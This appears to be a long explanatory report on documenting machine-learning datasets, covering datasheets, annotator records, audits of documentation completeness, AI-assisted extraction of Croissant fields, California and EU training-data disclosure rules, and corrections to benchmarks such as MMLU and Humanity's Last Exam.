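If the documentation says that call-centre staff did the labelling, readers can see a possible conflict of interest, because the staff may have been reluctant to blame colleagues. A researcher studying complaints about staff could then ask outsiders to recheck a sample, but would have no reason to do so if the documentation said only "trained annotators".

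The annotators agreed on 88 per cent of the complaints, and 420 of their disagreements were between billing and connection. A user who doesn't need that distinction can merge the two categories, which raises agreement to 96.4 per cent (4,820 of 5,000). A user comparing two models can score them separately on the agreed and disputed complaints, to see whether one is ahead only where the annotators were divided.

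The last answer would lead a personnel department to reject the dataset for judging employees. It would also keep a team that wants to find urgent complaints from training a model on labels that don't record urgency.

The useful answers would take perhaps an hour to write, provided the makers had kept the necessary records. If the supervisor's decisions had overwritten the original labels, nobody could count the disagreements.

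### Snapshots and hindsight

Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Documenting Data Production Processes*, accept that datasheets and similar documents provide a useful snapshot of a dataset, but object that datasets keep changing as people relabel, update and reuse them. *Symphony* (2022), which presents a tool for building interactive displays of data and models, adds that such documents are separate from the data, so somebody has to update them by hand. Gebru and colleagues recommend updating the datasheet with each new version of a dataset that changes infrequently, and acknowledge that their questions may not suit one that changes all the time.

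Documentation written after a dataset is built can also make a messy history look tidy. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) observes that people mainly create documentation once the data exists. Hutchinson and colleagues criticise the justifications that makers sometimes produce afterwards for datasets they assembled in a hurry or because the data happened to be available.

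Suppose the complaints team began by labelling the cause of each problem, so that a request for a refund over a failed connection was labelled "connection". After 2,000 complaints, the team switched to labelling what the customer wanted and rechecked only some of the earlier ones. A datasheet written at the end might give only the final rule. Users would then mistake labels left over from the first rule for careless errors, although the annotators had followed their instructions.

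Reading the questions in advance makes this less likely, but users cannot tell from a finished datasheet whether its authors did so. A dated entry in an implementation diary would solve the problem. Hutchinson and colleagues compare these entries to the comments programmers leave in their code. Computer records may show when a rule changed, but someone has to write down why.

### What annotators asked for

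Miceli and colleagues propose documenting the production of data as well as the finished dataset. They worked for two and a half years with the two outsourcing firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia, starting with their 2019 fieldwork on annotation. They drew on 33 interviews with workers, managers and clients, and ran five online workshops in which participants redesigned the firms' documents. By then the Sofia firm was passing most of its projects to workers in Syria through a partner organisation.

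Both firms had already begun documenting more, but for their own reasons. In 2019 much of the Buenos Aires firm's documentation tracked individual workers' mistakes for a scoreboard the whole company could see. The firm later built a wiki for each project to preserve knowledge and train staff. Clients began requesting additions, and one team leader wondered who the documents were for. The Sofia firm set out each project's scope in a form, partly to stop clients from adding requirements later. The form was in English, which most of the Syrian workers did not speak.

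A role-playing exercise at one workshop showed how easily a client can overlook what annotators need. The Syrian workers had annotated thermal video for three university researchers who wanted to detect people falling into the water at a harbour. When the researchers played annotators, they wrote down sensible questions about categories, difficult cases and the precision required. The real annotators added questions the researchers had missed, about how much they would earn and whether the data could harm the people in it or distress the people labelling it.

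Across the two firms, workers asked for:

- the client's identity, the product the data would train and the source of the data, with a warning about violent or offensive material;
- detailed category definitions, examples of difficult cases and the standard for accepting or rejecting work;
- a log of changes to the project, with the date and the name of the person who recorded each one;
- the project's difficulty, team and pay;
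- a report at the end on what went wrong and whether the pay had matched the effort;
- a way to send feedback to the client.

The workers' priorities differed with their terms of employment. The Syrian workers, who split a project's fee equally without knowing in advance how many people would share it, cared most about pay. The Buenos Aires workers had fixed salaries but faced performance reviews, so they cared more about what each client expected.

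Several of these requests would also help later users of the dataset. They could see from the log whether a definition had changed partway through, and from the list of difficult cases how annotators had handled them. The details of pay matter mainly to the workers, although splitting pay equally regardless of effort also gives each person less reason to take extra care. Miceli and colleagues did not measure whether any of this affected the labels.

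Publishing such records would be difficult. Managers in Buenos Aires restricted access to the wikis, or kept them vague, because clients wanted confidentiality. A firm that can't show its own annotators a project's full documentation is unlikely to publish it.

The study is good evidence of what these workers wanted, but the firms influenced who took part. The Buenos Aires firm declined to invite a client or to hold a session without managers. The Syrian workers had their own session, where they mostly talked about earning a living wage. Both firms also deliberately hired disadvantaged people and were willing to spend years discussing their methods with researchers, so other outsourcing firms may be less receptive.

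### Recording a category without questioning it

An earlier objection concerns what a standard form leaves out. The datasheet has a question on whether a dataset identifies subpopulations, for instance by age or gender. In *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue that disclosing the presence of racial categories does nothing to question them. Dataset creators can answer the question without mentioning how crude the categories are or what assumptions lie behind them.

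In their example, a client of the Sofia firm ordered photographs of faces for an identity-checking system. The client wanted five ethnicities: Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. The firm's founder told the researchers that it was "very debatable" whether these could classify the world's people, but the firm did not negotiate the list. A datasheet could accurately report the five categories and the number of photographs in each, and a reader might take the categories as settled fact.

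The objection is slightly unfair to the datasheet, because the makers must also explain, in answer to the same question, how they identified each group. If they wrote "the client supplied the list and our staff judged from appearance", a critical reader would have plenty to criticise. But the answer helps only after the dataset exists, and the makers can give it without considering whether they needed the categories at all.

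Other formats had similar gaps. Miceli and colleagues compared six proposed or completed forms of documentation. Five described what the dataset contained, but only two covered the definitions and instructions for annotators. Only one explained the reasons for the categories, and one described how to resolve discrepancies.

A simple improvement would be to ask who chose the categories and what alternatives they rejected. Hutchinson and colleagues' design document already has a place for this. Miceli and colleagues would probably consider it insufficient, because people seldom write down decisions that seem obvious to them. They recommend "reflexivity", meaning that everyone involved should examine how their own position and their field's habits shape the data. They also warn that companies may treat the documents as paperwork if regulators merely demand them.

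An extra question can show later users who made the decision, and so where to direct a complaint, though it can't give an outsourcing firm the power to refuse a client's list.

### A shared format and its cost

The best argument for standard questions is that they make datasets easier to compare. A company choosing between two sets of complaints can find the source, annotators and licence of each under the same questions. If each team wrote its dataset's history in its own way, the company would have to search both accounts and might not notice that one said nothing about the annotators. *TEDI* (2025), which proposes indicators for comparing dataset documentation, notes that even the existing formats make comparison hard because they focus on different issues.

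This defence is compatible with most of the criticism. Miceli and colleagues want documents that different groups can adapt but that keep a stable core, and the workers in their study favoured simple inputs such as checklists. A dataset could therefore have a short standard form for comparison and a linked log for anyone who needs the history. But this would be more work for the dataset's makers, and much of the benefit would go to other people.

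Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet will always take time to write, although it may save its writers from answering the same questions repeatedly. Documentation can take up a large share of a small project. An analyst at the Buenos Aires firm gave the example of a client who buys 80 hours of work, 20 of which go to documentation. An engineer in Barcelona told the same researchers that documentation was not one of his assigned tasks and that he couldn't miss a deadline to do it. Of the groups interviewed for the 2021 study, computer vision companies seemed the least inclined to document their work.

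Documenting a dataset can also help its creators. *Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) draws recommendations from interviews with dataset creators. The makers of WorldStrat, a collection of satellite images, released the code that builds the dataset along with a long datasheet. When they found errors, they could correct the code and run it again instead of starting over. Another creator had to redo a lot of work because the team could not easily recreate its process.

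But authors who expect reviewers to penalize a paper for stating its limitations still have a reason to write "agreement was high" even when the exact figures are available.

### Does documentation change what people do?

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets in a randomised experiment, which also appeared as a journal article in 2021. The 23 participants were machine learning practitioners, eight of them students. They read about a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to recognise repeat offenders and detect suspicious behaviour on camera, and received a sample of 171 photographs of faces. Boyd deliberately chose an unbalanced sample, in which about 71 per cent appeared to show men and 89 per cent white people.

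Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Everyone had about 25 minutes to explore the material and make a plan while thinking aloud. Boyd then asked questions, ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues, and recorded when each person first raised such an issue. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often, and relied on it heavily to work out the details of a problem.

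The datasheet helped them considerably by stating that the source of the photographs was mostly male and white, and that the people in them had not necessarily consented. The result may therefore partly show that people notice a problem when they read about it in a document. Pointing out problems is a large part of what documentation is for, but the author must know about the problem and be willing to admit it. The experiment doesn't show what a vague datasheet would achieve.

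The sample was also small, with each person making up about 9 per cent of the datasheet group. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, when participants may have been unusually alert to race and policing. Because participants produced plans rather than finished systems, the study can't show whether noticing a problem would have changed what they built.

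Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer questions from the datasheet. The participants did not connect the questions with the harms a dataset might cause. They often struggled to supply what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know, and they wanted as much automation as possible.

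These findings are evidence that answering the questions does not by itself make authors reflect. Two of the researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had helped to create the datasheet, which makes the unflattering result more credible. A study of fourteen people at one company cannot show how common the problem is, but it suggests that authors need examples of how a fact about a dataset leads to harm. If the complaints dataset's author were simply asked about the annotators, they might write only "call-centre staff". A prompt that mentioned conflicts of interest would be more likely to make them think about complaints against colleagues.

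Documentation also has no effect if nobody reads it. Some workers at the Buenos Aires firm did not know they could consult other projects' wikis, and others did not think to. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which found that the documentation of public datasets was never sufficient for model teams to understand the data. Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners about putting documentation into practice and concluded that an organisation has to decide why and how to document, and what to include.

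*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* describes a tool that is also meant to change authors' behaviour. It prompts data scientists to consider the sections of a *model card*, a similar document for models, while they are still developing the model, so they don't have to remember the datasheet's advice about timing.

Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) offer a newer format in *Eval Factsheets*, a 27-question form for documenting how an evaluation works, including who or what judges the answers and whether the test items may have been in models' training data. They completed it for ImageNet and two language-model benchmarks, which shows that the form can describe very different evaluations. Finding out whether it helps people choose a better benchmark would take an experiment more like Boyd's.

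## Checking how much the documentation discloses

Documentation can change what people do only if it contains information they can use. Several teams have counted how many datasets have documentation and how many of its fields are filled in. These counts are useful, but a filled field can be as uninformative as a blank one.

### Grading an answer

For each answer, an auditor can ask what decision it might change. Take the question of how many people labelled each item:

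| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | No mention anywhere in the documentation |
| Filled | "Multiple annotators reviewed the data." |
| Informative | "Two people labelled each item, and a supervisor settled the 600 disagreements." |
| Not applicable | "A thermometer supplied the values, so there were no annotators." |

Only an answer graded "informative" could change how somebody uses the dataset. Auditors use the "not applicable" grade to avoid counting a reasonable gap as a failure. A ten-field form with text in nine fields and usable facts in three is 90 per cent complete but 30 per cent informative.

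Auditors also need to decide beforehand where to look, because authors spread the facts across papers, appendices and websites. Grading answers is itself a labelling task, so a second person should grade at least a sample.

### Dataset cards and datasheets

The largest count of this kind covers Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models. Each dataset there can have a description page, called a *dataset card*, and the site suggests five sections for it. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023 and found that only 7,433 of them (30.9 per cent) had a card with any text.

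Yang and colleagues used software to search these cards for the suggested section titles and check whether anything followed them. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0 per cent had all five sections, compared with 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads. Most datasets had no card, but those with cards accounted for 95.0 per cent of all downloads. The study can't show whether good cards attract users or whether dataset makers have more reason to write them when their datasets are popular.

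Calling these cards "complete" is generous, because a card would need only one sentence under each heading to qualify. In the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up 2.1 per cent of the text, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up almost 70 per cent. The method could also be too harsh, since a card that described its limitations thoroughly under a different heading would count as incomplete.

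Conference papers show better what researchers disclose when reviewers are reading. For *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024) read 238 papers from the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They included every dataset paper from 2021 and 2022 and a random 80 of the 193 from 2023. The share with a datasheet was 48 per cent in 2021, 62 per cent in 2022 and 53 per cent in 2023. These are minimum figures because they exclude datasheets that authors had posted elsewhere.

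They found that authors usually disclosed what kind of people had done the labelling. But 13 of the 41 papers that used crowd workers didn't name the platform that supplied them, so readers could not look into the working conditions. More than half of the papers used data that somebody else had already collected. These papers described the collection method with words such as "collected" or "exported", which left readers unsure whether the authors had downloaded a finished file or scraped a website and cleaned the results.

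### When auditors disagree

Judging whether an answer is good enough is harder than checking that it exists. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues tried to do this for 25 NeurIPS datasets. They borrowed standards from archivists and data curators, whose job is to keep records usable for future readers, and set out 19 dimensions, such as ethics, annotation and representativeness. Each dimension has a minimum standard, which a dataset passes or fails, and a standard of excellence, which it meets fully, partly or not at all.

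Six of the 25 datasets had no datasheet or similar document. For the rest, the raters sometimes disagreed widely about the same text. For one dataset's "reliability", one rater gave no credit, another gave partial credit because the datasheet had a section on maintenance, and a third gave full credit for the maintenance plan and a permanent identifier. Archivists call data reliable when it accurately represents the facts it is about. The third rater apparently used the engineering sense of the word, in which something is reliable if it keeps working.

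Raters disagreed on 32 per cent of ratings in the training round and 7 per cent in the last. Bhardwaj and colleagues had rewritten their instructions after each round, but the raters had also gained practice, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the fall. In the final evaluations, raters also read one another's comments and revised their own ratings. A new team using the scheme should therefore expect to disagree on more than 7 per cent of ratings.

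One way to avoid these arguments is to have software check only whether facts are present in a fixed format. Muthu and Shalen (2026) scored four widely used medical imaging datasets this way in *VIDS*. Five of their 22 criteria concern provenance: who annotated each image, their qualifications, the tool they used, the date, and whether anyone reviewed the work. A dataset gets one point for a fact that software can read and half a point for one that appears only elsewhere, such as in an accompanying paper.

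| Dataset | Contents | Provenance score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| LIDC-IDRI | Chest CT scans | 1.0 |
| BraTS | Brain MRI scans | 0.5 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 0 |
| Medical Segmentation Decathlon | Scans for ten different tasks | 0 |

The average score is 0.4 out of 5, but a low score does not mean that little is known about a dataset's labels. Muthu and Shalen are promoting their own standard, and they score older datasets against requirements that did not exist when those datasets were released. LIDC-IDRI's makers described their labelling procedure in a paper and deliberately withheld the radiologists' names. CheXpert's labels come from software that read radiologists' reports, so a field for each annotator's qualifications hardly applies.

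A dataset can also pass the new standard's checks without telling users everything they need to know. Muthu and Shalen converted 100 of the LIDC-IDRI scans to their format, and the result passed all 21 automatic checks. In the annotator field, they entered "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel" because the individual identities were no longer available. The entry is accurate, but users still can't find out whether one radiologist marked more growths than the others. Muthu and Shalen acknowledge that their standard requires makers to document quality but doesn't require the quality to be good.

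### Thirty fields in 602 papers

The most detailed audit so far, *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), measures papers against Croissant, the machine-readable format for describing datasets. It searched 602 papers, mostly about popular Hugging Face datasets, for the information needed to fill 30 Croissant fields. Ten of these are basic, such as the dataset's name and licence, and the other 20 belong to the responsible-AI extension.

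A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read every paper and drafted an entry for each field, leaving the field blank if the paper had nothing relevant. For 102 of the papers, 22 volunteers compared the drafts with the text. At least three people rated each of the 3,060 entries as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and could supply a correction. No human reviewed the entries for the other 500 papers.

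On average, the papers documented 19.2 of the 30 fields, or 64 per cent. Papers on question-answering benchmarks did best, with 21.0 fields, and those on robotics datasets did worst, with 17.7. The gaps were very uneven:

| Information | Papers checked by people | Papers read only by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 95% | 90% |
| How annotators assigned labels | 93% | 85% |
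| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Analysis of annotation quality | 67% | 43% |
| Number of labels per item | 57% | 41% |
| Maintenance plan | 51% | 35% |
| Annotators' demographics | 43% | 30% |
| Annotation platform | 34% | 34% |
| Collection dates | 26% | 21% |
| Licence | 24% | 19% |
| Treatment of missing data | 13% | 5% |

Almost all of the 102 papers checked described how annotators assigned the labels, but only 57 per cent stated how many labels each item received. Readers of the other papers couldn't tell whether a label was one person's opinion or a majority vote. An auditor who checked only how labels were assigned would miss this and conclude that the labelling was well documented. Even this audit counts a field as documented if it has any content, so one vague sentence about possible errors would count as documenting known limitations.

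Some of the information missing from papers is available elsewhere. Arda and colleagues counted only what a paper itself stated, so they excluded licences given only on the dataset card. Wu and colleagues also searched supplementary files and hosting sites, and found a licence for all but 36 of their 238 papers. The two studies cover different papers, but much of the gap between 24 per cent and 85 per cent probably reflects where the auditors looked. A reader who has only the paper still can't see the licence, though this is a less serious problem than if no licence existed.

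The average of 19.2 also depends on who filled in the form. The checked papers averaged 21.7 documented fields and the others 18.7. Nearly a third of that gap comes from the field for whether a dataset's makers keep updating it, which was filled in for every checked paper but only 8 per cent of the others, probably because the volunteers settled on an answer where the model had left a blank. The choice of papers may explain some of the remaining gap, since Arda and colleagues picked the checked papers by hand and selected the others automatically by downloads.

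### What the reviewers disagreed about

All the reviewers of an entry gave it the same rating in 61.5 per cent of cases. Arda and colleagues report Gwet's AC1, the agreement statistic that stays high when most ratings are the same, alongside Krippendorff's alpha. Since 83.4 per cent of all ratings were "correct", AC1 is the more flattering choice here, but it still varies widely between fields:

| Field | AC1 |
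|---|---|
| Whether the dataset receives updates | 0.96 |
| How the makers filled in missing values | 0.93 |
| Cleaning and formatting | 0.46 |
| Analysis of annotation quality | 0.45 |
| Publisher | −0.09 |

The reviewers agreed about missing values mainly because hardly any paper mentioned them, so high agreement here shows only that reviewers can tell when information is absent. They disagreed about "publisher" because its definition was unclear. Some thought it meant the website hosting the dataset, some the conference that published the paper, and others the authors' university. A better definition in the format could resolve this, but more careful reading would not have.

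Reviewers' low agreement on the annotation quality field matters more to someone judging a dataset's labels. A paper may mention a pilot round in one section, an annotator agreement statistic in another and the removal of bad annotators in an appendix. Reviewers must decide how much of this belongs in the field, and whether an entry that includes only the statistic is correct or partly correct.

### Asking a model to fill in the form

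CroissantMiner also tests how well models can provide the automation that practitioners want. Arda and colleagues ran 24 extraction systems on the papers and scored each system's entries from 0 to 1, penalizing answers invented where the paper had none. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the whole paper in one pass, scored highest, at 0.709. The weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 0.391.

Dividing the work between several steps or specialised agents made the results worse. With Sonnet 4.6, four such arrangements scored between 0.566 and 0.652. They left 10.9 to 14.8 per cent of the responsible-AI fields documented in the papers blank, compared with 2.4 per cent for the single pass. The relevant facts are often spread over several sections, and a system that divides up the fields or the text can misplace or lose them.

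The study's newest models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so 0.709 is best read as a lower bound on what current models can do. Another model, GLM-5, scored the long answers. It agreed with the human verdict on 71.5 per cent of 200 difficult entries, almost as often as two people agreed with each other. When it disagreed, it was usually more lenient.

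A more lasting finding concerns the people who check a model's draft. Arda and colleagues had reviewers redo ten papers starting from drafts by GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model did far better against the answers that had started from its own drafts:

| Model | Score when reviewers started from Sonnet 4.5's drafts | Score when reviewers started from GPT-5.4's drafts |
|---|---|---|
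| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.673 | 0.930 |

The ranking of the other systems stayed much the same, so the benchmark is still a reasonable way to compare them. But the reviewers had evidently accepted many entries that they would have written differently. ImageNet's workers were in a similar position, since they also judged proposed answers.

An author who checks a model's draft of their own documentation may do the same. The mistakes are also easy to miss. Of the ratings that recorded a fault in a draft, 43.0 per cent concerned incomplete answers and only 9.7 per cent invented ones. An author will probably notice a false statement about their dataset, but may not notice that the draft omits how the team settled disagreements. A model also cannot extract a fact that the authors never recorded. Scores fell steadily as the papers' documentation became sparser, while paper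 length made no measurable difference.

These tools matter more now because NeurIPS requires every dataset submitted in 2026 to come with a Croissant file that includes the responsible-AI fields. Arda and colleagues report that 16 per cent of authors in the 2025 datasets track had trouble submitting, mainly because of hosting restrictions and difficulty producing Croissant files. Only about half of the papers used to have a datasheet, and the rule should change that. But since every accepted dataset will have a file, having one will no longer be a sign of care. Reviewers will have to read the entries to judge that, and an author short of time can now produce 30 plausible ones in minutes.

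### California's disclosure law

Conference rules don't apply to the private collections that companies use to train their largest models. In December 2025, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, found that training data was still among the most opaque subjects. According to Orr, companies were especially opaque about how they acquire the data and its characteristics. California made disclosure compulsory shortly afterwards.

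California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 3111 of the state's Civil Code requires the developer of a generative AI system to publish a "high-level summary" of its training data before offering the system to Californians, even if the system is free. The duty covers systems released since the start of 2022 and applies again after each substantial modification. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and military or national security systems available only to the federal government. Companies that fine-tune someone else's model may also have to comply, as Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) explain in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*.

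The law lists twelve kinds of information. The table below compares them with OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a page of five short paragraphs covering all of the company's systems:

| Required information | OpenAI's answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, synthetic data | Filled, with no source named |
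| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world | Filled |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | Filled, though the law allows ranges |
| Types of data or, for labelled datasets, types of labels | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Filled, with no types of labels |
| Whether any is under copyright, trademark or patent | Some may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain | Filled |
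| Whether the developer bought or licensed it | Partners provide access to some of it | Filled, indirectly |
| Whether it includes personal information | Some of it may | Filled |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | Some of it may | Filled |
| Cleaning and its purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy | Filled |
| Collection period | From about 2018 to the present | Informative |
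| Date of first use | 2021 | Informative |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes | Informative |

All twelve questions get some answer, but only three answers give a definite fact. Three others are hedged with "may". Almost any large web collection may contain personal information, so that answer tells a reader nothing specific about OpenAI's data. Because one page covers every system, readers also can't use it to compare two of the company's models.

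The types of labels are the most relevant omission for anyone interested in how people made the data. OpenAI mentions human trainers but not what they judged or what categories they used. Even a fuller disclosure would leave large gaps, because the law does not require disclosure of the annotators' instructions, how many people judged each item or how often they agreed.

None of this shows that OpenAI has broken the law, which requires only a high-level summary. The law contains no penalties, and the state would probably have to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law. Other companies seem likely to copy OpenAI's approach. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that many developers appeared to be waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to publish first.

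A summary that follows the law's own headings is easier to check but not necessarily more informative. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has numbered headings for the items the law lists. Under the heading for purpose, the company writes that its datasets further its mission to unite emotional intelligence with "raw intelligence", which would not help a customer choose a chatbot for a hospital.

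### The European summary

The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train each general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) limits developers' freedom over the summary's form by providing a template meant as a "common minimal baseline". The template has sections on the model and the size of its training data, on each type of source, and on how the developer dealt with copyright reservations and illegal content.

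The duty began in 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began.

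OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which followed in September, discloses considerably more than the Californian page. It names the company's web crawler, GPTBot, and three earlier models that generated synthetic training data. It gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for some of the data. It also states that experienced professionals created examples of real office work for training, but not how many professionals there were or how anyone checked their work.

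The two summaries also give different start dates. In the Californian summary, OpenAI says it started collecting data in about 2018, but the European summary gives the period for crawled data as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. Both can be true if OpenAI later acquired pages that somebody else had crawled earlier. The Californian law covers the period in which "the data in the datasets were collected", but 2013 is the more useful date for a reader who wants to know how old the material is.

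Several answers on the European template still give little information. The top size band is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so models trained on 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens fall in the same band. Common Crawl is the only public dataset that OpenAI names. According to the news outlet PYMNTS, the template calls for a list of the top 10 per cent of scraped domain names by volume of data, or the top 5 per cent for small companies. In the field for domain names, OpenAI instead describes kinds of website, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". A newspaper can't tell from this whether its site was a major source. The AI Office will have to decide whether such an answer is detailed enough.

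### What went in, and why

Orr objects that even a much fuller list would describe what a company included in its training data but not why. The reasons determine whose writing a model learns from and whose a filter removes, and people who don't know the reasons can't easily challenge them. Orr adds that a tidied-up history hides that people could have decided differently.

The summary for GPT-6 Astra supports this criticism. Six of its entries mention filtering for quality, but none defines it. The developers of Olmo 3, by contrast, published the data used to train their quality filter. The reason for filtering C4 with a crude list of obscene words came out in interviews, and no list of the dataset's contents would have revealed it.

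But many readers mainly need to know what went into the training data. An illustrator wants to know whether a company used their drawings, and the makers of a benchmark want to know whether its questions were included. The companies' reasons would help neither of them. The most immediate problem is that the present summaries disclose too little about the data's contents. Orr attributes part of the vagueness to copyright lawsuits, which give companies an incentive to avoid specifics. A company that admitted using a particular archive might give the archive's owner evidence for a lawsuit.

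A company's reasons for filtering a dataset are also harder to check than the dataset's contents. If the law required companies to explain their filters, lawyers could write the explanations afterwards, and these might be as tidy as the accounts Orr criticises. A dated record made at the time would be better evidence, but companies would have more reason to keep it private.

### Trade secrets and partial disclosure

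The companies mainly object that their choice of data is part of what makes one model better than another. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025 to block the law. The company argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It claims that the law is too vague and that forced disclosure would violate the US Constitution by taking its property without compensation and compelling it to speak.

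A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The judge criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law while the case continues, so the constitutional questions remain open. Developers must still publish their summaries in the meantime.

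The strength of the objection depends on how much detail the law requires. xAI has published a summary that names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. If that is enough, the law burdens xAI very little. If the state can insist on named sources, xAI has a more serious argument, because a rival that learned of a valuable and little-known archive could obtain it too. California's lawyers maintain that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. That helps their case in court, but it also implies that the public may not get much more information than it has now. One appeal judge asked where the state's power to demand information would end.

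MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports on a court brief supporting the law from two AI policy organisations and a group of researchers. They argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, because undisclosed data can include personal information, illegal material or benchmark contamination (test questions that the model has already seen). Companies' claim to secrecy is harder to defend in the case of contamination, because the public already relies on their benchmark scores.

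The trade-secret objection is stronger against what Orr wants than against the present law. A list of large public websites would surprise few competitors, but a detailed account of why a company kept some pages and discarded others would come close to showing them how to copy its methods. There is still a good case for partial disclosure, with companies publishing the facts that help users most and rivals least. These probably include the types of labels, the number of people who judged each item, how often they agreed, and which benchmarks the company searched for and removed from its training data. Companies seem to have some room to do this, since OpenAI included facts in its European summary that it left out of its Californian one.

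Companies could give more sensitive material to a regulator in confidence. The AI Office can already demand documents, so it could compare a company's internal records of its filters and annotation instructions with the published summary. The public would have to trust the office's judgement, and outside researchers could not repeat the check. But the office could at least find out whether "filtered for quality" refers to a considered policy or a crude filter like C4's list of obscene words.

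## Correcting or withdrawing a published dataset

When someone finds a fault in a published dataset, its makers can warn users, correct the fault, remove the affected items or withdraw the whole dataset. None of these changes the copies that people have already downloaded.

| Response | New scores compared with old ones | Copies already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the file and publish a warning | Comparable, faults included | Stay the same, and their users may never see the warning |
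| Correct it under a new version number | Comparable only after rescoring old answers or rerunning old models | Keep the fault |
| Remove items | Comparable if someone recalculates the old scores on the remaining items | Keep the removed items |
| Withdraw the dataset | No official copy for new tests | Stay in circulation, often without a licence or documentation |

### Flagging errors in MMLU

MMLU is a popular multiple-choice test of language models covering 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 random questions from each subject. More than 9 per cent of these questions had a fault, and the team estimated that 6.49 per cent of the whole benchmark was faulty. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions checked.

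The result, MMLU-Redux, is closer to a detailed warning than a correction. It keeps the original labels but records the type of fault in each faulty question, so users can leave those questions out. New labels would not have repaired all of them, since one econometrics question, for example, refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

Gema and colleagues report large changes in ranking in the worst subjects. In virology, they compare the model Llama 3.1 405B's 16th place on a public leaderboard with its first place in a group of ten models once they excluded the faulty questions. The leaderboard has many more models, and Llama had been eighth among those ten. Only 43 of the sampled virology questions were sound, so its new score of 93 per cent means 40 right answers. Three other models also got 40, and the lowest-ranked of the ten got 37.

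The faulty questions can't explain why GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91 to 43 per cent. Even if a fifth of the questions had been faulty and GPT-4 had matched the recorded answer on every one, its original score would have been at most 54 per cent. The two figures probably come from different test conditions. The study is strong evidence that MMLU's scores in its worst subjects are unreliable, but much weaker evidence about which model is best.

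### Rewriting Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions across many academic fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain, with a note of the expertise needed to settle each one. Two outside teams of specialists separately proposed repairs to each faulty question, and internal experts chose the final version. The repairs could not change what a question was meant to test.

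Scores rose for every model in the main comparison, which used only the questions without images:

| Model | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

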